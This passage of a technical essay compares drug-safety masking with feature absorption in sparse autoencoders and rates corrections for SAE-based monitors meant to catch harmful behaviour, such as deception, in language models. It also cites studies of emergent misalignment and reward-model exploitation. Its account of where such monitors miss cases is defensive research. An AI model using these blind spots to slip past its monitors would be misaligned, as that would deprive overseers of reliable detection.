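Latent A's ratio is 1.8, below the usual threshold of 2, but it rises to 4.3 when latent B's transcripts are removed. Latent B fires in 5% of all transcripts and 60% of the flagged ones, so the masking ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The rule based on the information component gives the same result, with latent A's lower bound rising from −0.35 to 0.73.

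All three premises hold here. Latent A's nine flagged transcripts are in the data, latent B's transcripts raise the expected count from 2.1 to 5, and removing latent B's transcripts restores the ratio. The common latent masks the rare one, as with drugs. The same thing would happen if the team counted keywords, so the masking doesn't depend on A and B coming from an SAE.

Real latents overlap far more than those in the example. A side-effect report usually lists a few drugs, but an SAE that activates 59 latents on each token can activate thousands in one transcript. If latent B also fired in six of latent A's nine flagged transcripts, and in none of latent A's ordinary ones, deleting latent B's transcripts would leave latent A with 3 flagged transcripts out of 494 and lower its ratio from 1.8 to 1.4.

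Long transcripts make simple counts of firing even less useful. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed transcripts of about 50,000 tokens each from the board game Diplomacy. A latent that fires by chance on one token in 10,000 would fire at least once in 99% of such transcripts. A team would have to require stronger or repeated firing before counting a latent as present.

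Whether masking matters also depends on how the team uses the ratios. Suppose the team picks the 100 latents with the highest ratios instead of applying a threshold. Removing latent B's transcripts then changes little, because the ratios of all latents that don't overlap with B rise by the same factor.

A team might instead rank latents by the difference in firing frequency. Latent A fires in 0.9% of flagged transcripts and 0.5% of ordinary ones, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. For a given set of transcripts, this ranking is identical to a ranking by observed minus expected count, which the lasso compares with its penalty. Latent A's excess is 9 − 5 = 4. A common latent C that fires in 20,000 transcripts, 220 of them flagged, has a ratio of only 1.1 but an excess of 20, so it ranks above latent A. If latent C never fires alongside latent B, removing latent B's transcripts widens the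 gap, raising latent C's excess to 136 and latent A's to only 7. This ranking therefore favors common latents over rare ones whether or not there is any masking.

### How researchers select latents

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares sets of texts using the published method closest to the invented example. For each latent, it calculates the share of texts in each set on which the latent fires and subtracts one share from the other. It then examines the latents with the largest differences. In tests on texts with known differences in genre or tone, the top five latents matched the true difference fairly well, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.80 out of 1. Because the method ranks latents by difference, rare latents are more at risk of being crowded out than of being masked.

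Jiang and colleagues also use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to look for pairs of latents that fire in the same texts, and here masking can occur. Before normalisation, this measure is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected counts, which is the information component without shrinkage. When they added ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, to 990 others, the method found the planted pairs. In later tests on real text, they kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6. Suppose ten texts in 1,000 are Croatian and only those ten contain emojis. The NPMI is then 1, the maximum. If 100 of the other texts also contained emojis, it would fall to 0.48 and the pair would miss the cutoff, although the Croatian texts had not changed.

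Safety research more often compares how strongly latents fire. *SAFER* (2025) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It selects the latents whose activation differs most between preferred and rejected answers, then keeps those GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) looks for latents whose activations are distributed differently in reasoning steps that exploit the reward model than in normal steps.

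The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one area made it misbehave in many others. The researchers ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation increased. They kept the top 1,000 and tested each by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations. The ten latents that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour ranked between 10th and 573rd by activation increase.

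Masking can't occur in this comparison, because a latent's score depends only on its own activation on a fixed set of prompts. But higher-scoring latents can crowd it out of the top ranks. If a latent responds to only one prompt out of 44, averaging divides its increase by 44. The researchers steered only the top 1,000 latents, so nobody knows how many important ones ranked lower.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) changes the comparison model. It ranks latents by the difference between a model fine-tuned on harmful data and one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so changes due to the domain cancel out. This resembles an active comparator and has the same weakness, because a harmful change that both models share would also cancel out.

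Some methods adjust for other latents only after a first selection. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps between 16 and 256 latents with the largest standardised differences between two classes of text, then fits one L1-penalised regression to all of them. The regression can separate the selected latents from one another, but it can't recover any that the first step discarded. An adaptive lasso has the same problem when its first stage considers drugs one at a time.

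Removing dominant latents from a ranking can free places for others. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), latents aligned with the single direction along which activations vary most took many of the top places in a ranking by importance. These latents made up 0.72% to 3.92% of the active latents. Once they were excluded, SAEs trained from different random starting points shared 77.5% to 96% of their 50 most important latents. Excluding latents only shortens the list and leaves the other latents' scores unchanged. This differs from unmasking a drug signal, where removing the masking drug's reports changes every other drug's ratio.

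*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) presents the nearest published counterpart to an unmasking method. It builds on an existing technique, which uses a lasso to pick the latents that best distinguish two groups of texts. When most texts concern one subject, this technique tends to miss differences within rarer subjects. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract each subject's average from the latent values and the group labels, and give texts on rare subjects more weight.

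The test compared two groups of US Congress bill summaries. The groups differed on three government topics and three social-policy topics, and the goal was to find the social-policy differences while selecting only three latents. The table gives the F1 scores at the most unequal setting, where social policy was rarest in one group.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Descriptions based on randomly divided texts | 0.228 |
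| Ordinary lasso | 0.230 |
| Lasso after subtracting averages | 0.378 |
| Lasso after subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.534 |
| Descriptions based on correctly divided texts | 0.684 |

The ordinary lasso did no better than chance, and the adjusted lasso recovered much of what the ordinary one missed. This is strong evidence that common patterns can hide rare ones when researchers select latents, and that a statistical correction can help without changing the SAE. But there were six true differences and room for only three, so the problem is mainly that some differences crowded out others. The method also requires researchers to name the relevant subjects in advance, as stratification does in drug safety. It failed when a difference ran in opposite directions in two time periods, and a regression with separate effects for each period worked better there.

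Xu and colleagues took their methods from econometrics. None of these studies appears to mention masking in drug safety, and no earlier work seems to have compared such masking with absorption.

Even a latent that passes every statistical test may have no influence on the model's behaviour, just as an SDR may not reflect a drug's effect. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) ranked latents by an estimate of how much each one's direction made a bad answer more likely. In a model trained to give inaccurate health information, steering changed the misbehaviour for more of the top 100 latents on this ranking than of the top 100 ranked by activation difference. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that associations in ordinary data generally can't determine what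 an intervention will do. When they set single latents to zero, an estimate similar to Dupre la Tour and Mossing's correctly predicted whether the model's score for the answer would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe.

This objection matters more for steering than for monitoring, because a monitor needs a latent that fires when the behaviour occurs, whether or not the latent causes it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method is also useful here because it uses each latent's decoder direction, not its encoder, so it could give a high score to a general latent that absorption had stopped from firing. The team would still need a different way to read that direction during use, because the latent itself would not fire.

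Absorption and masking can also affect the same latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that one SAE may represent a feature with a single latent while another splits it across several or absorbs it into a more specific one, so a count for one latent may not be a count for the feature. Suppose that latent A's concept is present in 15 flagged transcripts, but a more specific latent has absorbed it in six of them. Removing latent B's transcripts corrects the expected count and raises latent A's ratio from 1.8 to 4.3, but the observed count still omits those six transcripts. If latent A had fired in them as well, the ratio after the removal would be 7.0.

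## Which drug-safety corrections work on latents

Masking in the literal sense can occur when a team chooses latents, and the drug-safety corrections then need little adaptation. Absorption is a different mechanism, so each correction needs a separate test there. The two-feature model from the absorption proof allows a first test, because it gives exact values for both latents before and after a correction. Calculations without a named source are new derivations, mostly from that model, and nobody appears to have tried them on a language model.

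### Unmasking when choosing latents

In the previous section's invented transcripts, removing latent B's transcripts unmasked latent A only because the two latents never fired together. If latent B had also fired in six of latent A's nine flagged transcripts and none of latent A's ordinary ones, the removal would have deleted most of the evidence about latent A.

Regression handles the overlap better. An unpenalized logistic regression on both latents gives latent A an odds ratio of about 3.5, compared with 1.8 when latent A is the only predictor. Reviewers flagged only 12% of latent B's transcripts, so latent B can't fully explain why they flagged all six of the shared ones, and the regression attributes part of the effect to latent A. However, an L1 penalty brings back the bias against rare latents. Once the model accounts for latent B, latent A has about 6 more flagged transcripts than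 expected, so a λ much above 6 sets its coefficient to zero.

Negative controls can also be used on latents. The team would pick latents with no plausible link to harmful behaviour, such as those for dates. If these never fire in latent B's transcripts, their ratios will be about 0.42 instead of 1, so the team can detect the masking before anyone has identified latent B. But if they fire as often in latent B's transcripts as elsewhere, their ratios will stay at 1 and the team won't detect the masking this way. This may be the usual case, because latents overlap far more than drugs do.

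### Removing the absorbing latent

Suppose the child's latent has fully absorbed the parent's direction and both features are present, so the activation is v₁ + v₂. The parent's latent should have a value of 1 but doesn't fire. The table shows its value after four kinds of removal.

| What the team does | What the encoder then reads | Parent's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the child's latent to zero | v₁ + v₂ | 0 |
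| Subtracts the child latent's decoder output | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracts only the child's own direction | v₁ | 1 |
| Excludes the child's latent and solves for the others again | v₁ + v₂ | 1 |

Setting the child's latent to zero is the most literal copy of deleting a drug's reports, but it leaves the parent's encoder row unchanged.

Subtracting the decoder output, v₂ + v₁, fails because it removes the parent's direction from the activation along with the child's. It also fails under partial absorption. If the child's latent has absorbed a share δ of the parent's direction, the parent's latent is 1 − δ both before and after the subtraction, because the parent's encoder row is perpendicular to the child's decoder column for every δ.

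Subtracting v₂ alone works, but the team has to know v₂. In the model, v₂ is the child's encoder row, and also what remains of the child's decoder column after removing its component along the parent's column. Chanin and colleagues did something similar when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before ablating it. Their experiment supports the separation but doesn't test the correction, because they measured the effect on the model's answer and not whether the "starts with S" latent began to fire.

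A team could also correct the encoder once instead of correcting every activation. Adding δ times the child's encoder row to the parent's encoder row gives (v₁ − δv₂) + δv₂ = v₁, which detects the parent whether or not the child is present. The team can calculate δ from the dot product of the two decoder columns.

Knowing which latents to correct for is harder. Looking for latents that fire together with the general latent doesn't help, because an absorbing latent fires instead of it. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents across 31 SAEs, and none fired only on tokens where the general latent fired.

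Decoder columns are a better but still rough guide. Chanin and colleagues report that an absorbing latent's column usually has a cosine similarity of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, more than 100 of 16,000 random directions would exceed 0.05. The "short" latent, at 0.12, would stand out, but weaker absorbing latents would not.

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to testing this kind of repair. It describes an SAE that recovers parent-child relations and uses them to improve its dictionary. The controlled tests use artificial data with 24 features, eight of which have two parents. In a separate test, the realignment step corrected absorption effectively. Zhang and colleagues studied real SAEs using 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, such as words starting with "st" within words starting with "s", and found the smallest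 latent that covered each concept. Only 0.8% of the pairs were still nested among the latents.

### Solving for the latents again

Sparse coding, which predates the SAE, keeps the decoder columns fixed and searches for the combination of latents that best explains each activation. An analyst can exclude one latent and rerun the search, which is much closer to deleting a drug's reports and recalculating the ratios.

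Matching pursuit, the sequential encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, normally picks the child's latent first in the model, which leaves nothing for the parent's latent to reconstruct. If the child's latent is excluded, the parent's latent fires at 1 and v₂ stays in the error. Solving for the remaining latents jointly under an L1 penalty gives nearly the same result, with the parent's latent at 1 − λ/2.

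Without the exclusion, joint inference doesn't help. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, favour joint inference because it allows "explaining away", in which evidence for one explanation weakens another. For example, wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, but a wet roof suggests rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely. They proved that an encoder with one weighted sum per latent generally can't reproduce this when columns overlap. But in an SAE with absorption, the child's column already includes the parent's direction, so explaining away keeps the parent's latent inactive.

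Vafaii and colleagues also built an SAE that learns its dictionary with joint inference. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat the Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting concepts with single latents, and it matched them after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion. Its training updates are adjusted so that it learns rare features as fast as common ones, and on artificial data it detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. These results are good evidence for training SAEs differently, but they don't show that a team can repair an SAE it already has.

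The evidence on repair is less encouraging. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced their encoders with a separate search for each input. This did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features, because the search couldn't compensate for dictionary columns that pointed in the wrong direction. Absorption is partly this kind of fault, since the child's column contains the parent's direction. But the experiment did not exclude any latents, so it doesn't rule out that excluding them could help.

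Exclusion also becomes less effective when several latents have absorbed the same direction. Suppose the SAE has another latent whose column combines v₁, v₂ and an unrelated direction v₃ in equal parts. Once the analyst excludes the child's latent, the new latent scores 1.15 and is selected instead, and the parent's latent fires at only 0.33. Karvonen and colleagues saw absorption shared among several latents, and Zhang and colleagues counted about 79 absorbing latents per letter in a Top-K SAE with 65,000 latents.

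The analyst could exclude every latent except the parent's. The search then fits only one column, and the result is the dot product of that column with the activation, which is a linear probe whose weights come from the SAE instead of from labels.

Sequential search is also slow for a monitor that has to keep up with a model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 13,000 tokens per second for the search on one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 million for a trained encoder, and recommends the search only for offline analysis. Excluding a latent also leaves its content unexplained, and the search may use unrelated latents to account for it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs already use accidental overlaps in this way.

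### Regression on several latents

In the model, f₁ + δf₂ is 1 when the parent is present and 0 when it is absent, so a classifier that uses both latents can undo absorption completely. This also works for partial absorption. In the artificial SAE where Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, adding 0.615 times the child's latent to the parent's latent gives 1.00, 0.90 and 0.77 for true strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75.

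The classifier has to learn that weight from labelled examples of the child. Suppose the team's examples include the parent alone but never with the child. The child's latent never fires on them, so it gets no weight, and the classifier scores 0 on an absorbed case. A probe trained on the raw activations of the same examples learns the direction v₁ and scores 1 on that case. This may be one reason Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that combinations of latents transferred less well to unfamiliar requests than probes did.

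Collecting examples for every absorbing latent would take a lot of labelling. In Zhang and colleagues' 65,000-latent SAE, it took 26 latents to cover half of a letter's absorbed tokens, and each absorbing latent typically accounted for about 1% of the tokens that the main latent missed. If a main latent misses 40% of true cases, an absorbing latent that accounts for 1% of those misses covers 0.4% of all true cases. A team would need about 1,250 labelled true cases to expect five examples for that latent.

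A sparsity penalty makes the problem worse. Chanin and colleagues selected latents using an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. If the loss averages over the labelled examples, as is usual, a latent that fires at strength 1 gets no weight unless it fires on more than 1% of them. For a latent that fires at strength 10, the threshold is 0.1%. Rare child latents can therefore drop out, just as rare drugs do.

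More labels can't always solve the problem, because absorbing latents are often less specific than the model assumes. About half of the tokens that activated Zhang and colleagues' absorbing latents did not start with the letter in question. One of these latents, 2108, absorbed 306 of the 682 S tokens that the main latent missed. But it responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including in "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with S, compared with 76% for the main latent.

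A classifier that flags a token whenever either latent fires would recover those 306 tokens but would also flag words like "estanding". Other active latents may help distinguish the two kinds of token. If none do, both kinds have the same latent values, so no classifier on latents can separate them, even though their raw activations differ.

These corrections can recover only the misses caused by absorption, because the other misses have no absorbing latent to remove or include. Absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of the misses in Zhang and colleagues' wider Top-K SAEs at an L0 of 80 or less, but for only 19% across all their SAEs.

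### Reading the parent's direction

A monitor can avoid learning a weight for every child by using the decoder columns. Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption by how much each latent contributes along the direction of a probe, p. Adding up these contributions gives a score for the concept:

f₁(d₁ · p) + f₂(d₂ · p) + f₃(d₃ · p) + … = p · (x̂ − b_dec)

Each d is a latent's decoder column. In the model, with p = v₁, the score is 1 both when the parent is alone and when both features are present, since (1 − δ) + δ = 1 in the second case. A rare child feature needs no labelled examples, because the SAE learned the child's decoder column from unlabelled text.

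The sum of the latents' contributions has to include the negative ones. On the token "stal", latent 2108 contributes 2.05 times as much of the S direction as the activation contains, so the other latents or the reconstruction error must cancel the excess. A monitor that added up only the positive contributions would overestimate how strongly the concept is present.

But the right-hand side of the formula is just the probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction, apart from a constant that shifts the cutoff. The raw activation's score is

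p · x = p · x̂ + p · (x − x̂)

The corrected monitor is therefore an ordinary probe that ignores whatever is in the reconstruction error. A team that already has p could apply it directly to x, which takes less compute and keeps that information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their probe did noticeably worse on unfamiliar data when they trained it on the reconstruction, which suggests that the lost information matters.

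The team might avoid labels altogether by taking the direction from the general latent's decoder column. In the model, this column is exactly v₁. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine between the "starts with S" latent's column and the probe is only about 0.6, which means much of what the column picks up would be something other than the first letter. No published test appears to measure how well reading this direction works as a monitor.

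The better reply is that latents help explain the probe's alarms. For the token "short", a probe gives one number, while the list of latent contributions shows that latent 1085 supplied the S direction and latent 6510 supplied none of it. A team could group alarms by the latents that supplied the direction, and so list the contexts that its general latent misses. Chanin and colleagues make the related suggestion that researchers might use absorption to learn which of a model's features are parents and which are children.

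There is little reason to use an SAE for detection when a probe is available. Latents are still useful for diagnosis because they can show what kind of case a monitor is missing, but they don't help with content that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Recall in each context

The equivalent of a subgroup analysis for a monitor is measuring recall separately in each context. In the running example, the parent's latent has an overall recall of 80%, but its recall is 100% when the child is absent and 0% when the child is present.

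Splitting recall by context avoids a problem with subgrouping in drug data. Qi and colleagues found that masking became much stronger among patients with HIV because the litigated drugs dominated that group's reports. Recall isn't measured against a comparison group, so another latent can't distort it in this way. If every case in a context is absorbed, the monitor's recall there is zero, which makes the gap easy to see.

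Testing known cases from each context also takes far fewer labels than random testing. If a monitor caught 90% of cases in a context, and its misses were independent, it would miss three known cases in a row with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Testing three cases from each of 100 contexts, 300 in all, would therefore expose every context where the monitor misses all cases, with little risk of a false alarm. A random sample would need about 3,000 true cases to be likely to include even one from a context that accounts for 0.1% of them.

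The saving depends on having the right list of contexts. Contributions along a probe's direction are a better source for this list than pairs in which a specific latent fires only when a general one does. Zhang and colleagues found that 70% of such pairs were real hierarchies when the general latent fired on under 1% of tokens, such as Reuters and CNN within news media. But these pairs leave out absorbed cases, where the general latent does not fire. The probe's contributions include the latents that fire in those cases.

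Measuring a latent's recall separately in each context finds gaps whatever their cause. Zhang and colleagues checked 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that a probe classified correctly but the main latent missed, and only 1 was a case of absorption. A search only for absorbing latents would have found almost nothing wrong, although the main latent consistently missed a recognisable group of words.

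### Negative and positive controls

Masking lowers the ratios of negative controls, but absorption does not. When neither feature is present in the model, both latents are zero for every δ, so a monitor with severe absorption looks the same on harmless texts as one with no absorption.

A team can still use negative controls to set a monitor's cutoff. It runs the monitor on texts that don't contain the behaviour and chooses a cutoff that keeps false alarms below a limit. If the monitor raises no alarms on n such texts, the true false-alarm rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. The texts should include difficult cases, such as the token "isStatic" for a corrected "starts with S" monitor. An absorbing latent fires on this token, but the word doesn't start with S.

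Finding gaps requires positive controls, meaning texts known to contain the behaviour. The team needs to find these texts without the monitor, because a latent has perfect recall on texts chosen for activating it. Qi and colleagues faced a similar circularity. Their index of how often a drug's bone-damage reports mention the jaw perfectly separated six drugs known for jaw damage from six known for damage elsewhere. They called this a consistency check, not a validation, because the index used the same report term that defines jaw damage.

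A dictionary supplies plenty of positive controls for spelling. To get them for deception, a team would probably have to instruct or train a model to deceive, and the results may not resemble deception in real use. Positive controls also show only whether the monitor catches the kinds of cases that someone thought to include.

### Running two monitors side by side

The parallel analysis in *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* keeps the original results alongside the unmasked ones. In VigiBase, 23% of reports listed at least one influential outlier, so discarding those reports would have removed a lot of data.

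The equivalent for a monitor is to raise an alarm when either the original latent or a corrected score passes its cutoff. Recall can't fall, because every original alarm remains. The corrected score can add false alarms, but at most as many as it would raise if used alone, so the team needs a limit on that number.

Suppose a latent screens a million texts a day, 100 of them harmful. It catches 80 of these and raises 1,000 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. A second monitor catches 18 of the 20 harmful texts that the latent missed. If it adds 100 false alarms, about 15% of the additional alarms are correct, but if it adds 1,000, fewer than 2% are. Limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless texts would still allow about 10,000 a day. To support the claim that it adds at most 100 a day, the second monitor would have to raise no additional alarms on about 30,000 harmless test texts.

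Lowering the threshold on the original latent can't recover fully absorbed cases, so a second monitor is easier to justify for them. The case for a second analysis is weaker when masking is mild, because a slightly lower threshold works almost as well.

The second monitor should probably be a probe on raw activations. It can catch absorbed cases and cases the SAE left in its reconstruction error, and its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the latent's. Cases where the probe fires but the latent does not are the most useful to read. They may be absorption or false alarms, so reviewers should judge them without knowing which monitor flagged them.

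Some of these unmatched alarms will be hard to classify. Qi and colleagues had the same difficulty with the 43 drug names that newly met their criteria after unmasking. They listed those names only as hypotheses, without running the rest of their checks on them. A safety team can't leave alarms unresolved, so the limit also has to depend on how many cases its reviewers can read.

### Verdicts on each correction

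The table also covers hedging and rare features with no latent. Removal can't help with either, because the child has no latent to remove. Adding up contributions barely helps with hedging. In the earlier one-latent example, the contribution along the child's direction is 0.28 when the child is present and 0.22 when it is absent, compared with 1 and 0 for the raw activation.

Verdicts marked "E" rest on at least one experiment with SAEs or probes, and those marked "D" rest only on derivation. The two experimental verdicts on choosing latents come from Xu, Liu and Ai's test on bill summaries, where the problem was mainly crowding out.

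| Correction | Masking in the choice of latents | Absorption | Hedging | No latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dominant or absorbing latent | Works if the latents rarely fire together (D) | Fails with a standard encoder (D) | Fails (D) | Fails (D) |
| Subtract the child's own direction | Does not apply | Works if the direction is known (D) | Corrects the parent's latent but does not detect the child (D) | Fails (D) |
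| Exclude the latent and solve again | Does not apply | Works for one absorbing latent, less well for several (D) | Fails (D) | Fails (D) |
| Regression on latents | Works after adjusting for subject; a penalty can drop rare latents (E) | Works with labelled examples of each child (D) | Fails (D) | Fails (D) |
| Add up contributions along a probe's direction | Does not apply | Works, with some false alarms (D) | Barely helps (D) | Fails (D) |
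| Probe on raw activations | Does not apply | Works, as on "short" (E) | Works with labels for the child (D) | Works if the model represents the concept linearly (D) |
| Separate results for each context | Works if the team can name the contexts (E) | Finds gaps but does not close them (E) | Finds gaps (D) | Finds gaps (D) |
| Negative controls | Reveal masking if they rarely fire with the masker (D) | Set the cutoff but cannot find gaps (D) | Limit false alarms (D) | Cannot find gaps (D) |
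| Positive controls | Show whether known relevant latents are selected (D) | Find gaps in the cases they cover (D) | Find gaps in the cases they cover (D) | Find gaps in the cases they cover (D) |
| Parallel analysis | Keeps the original selection (D) | Works if the second monitor catches absorbed cases (D) | Works if the second monitor is a probe (D) | Works if the second monitor is a probe (D) |
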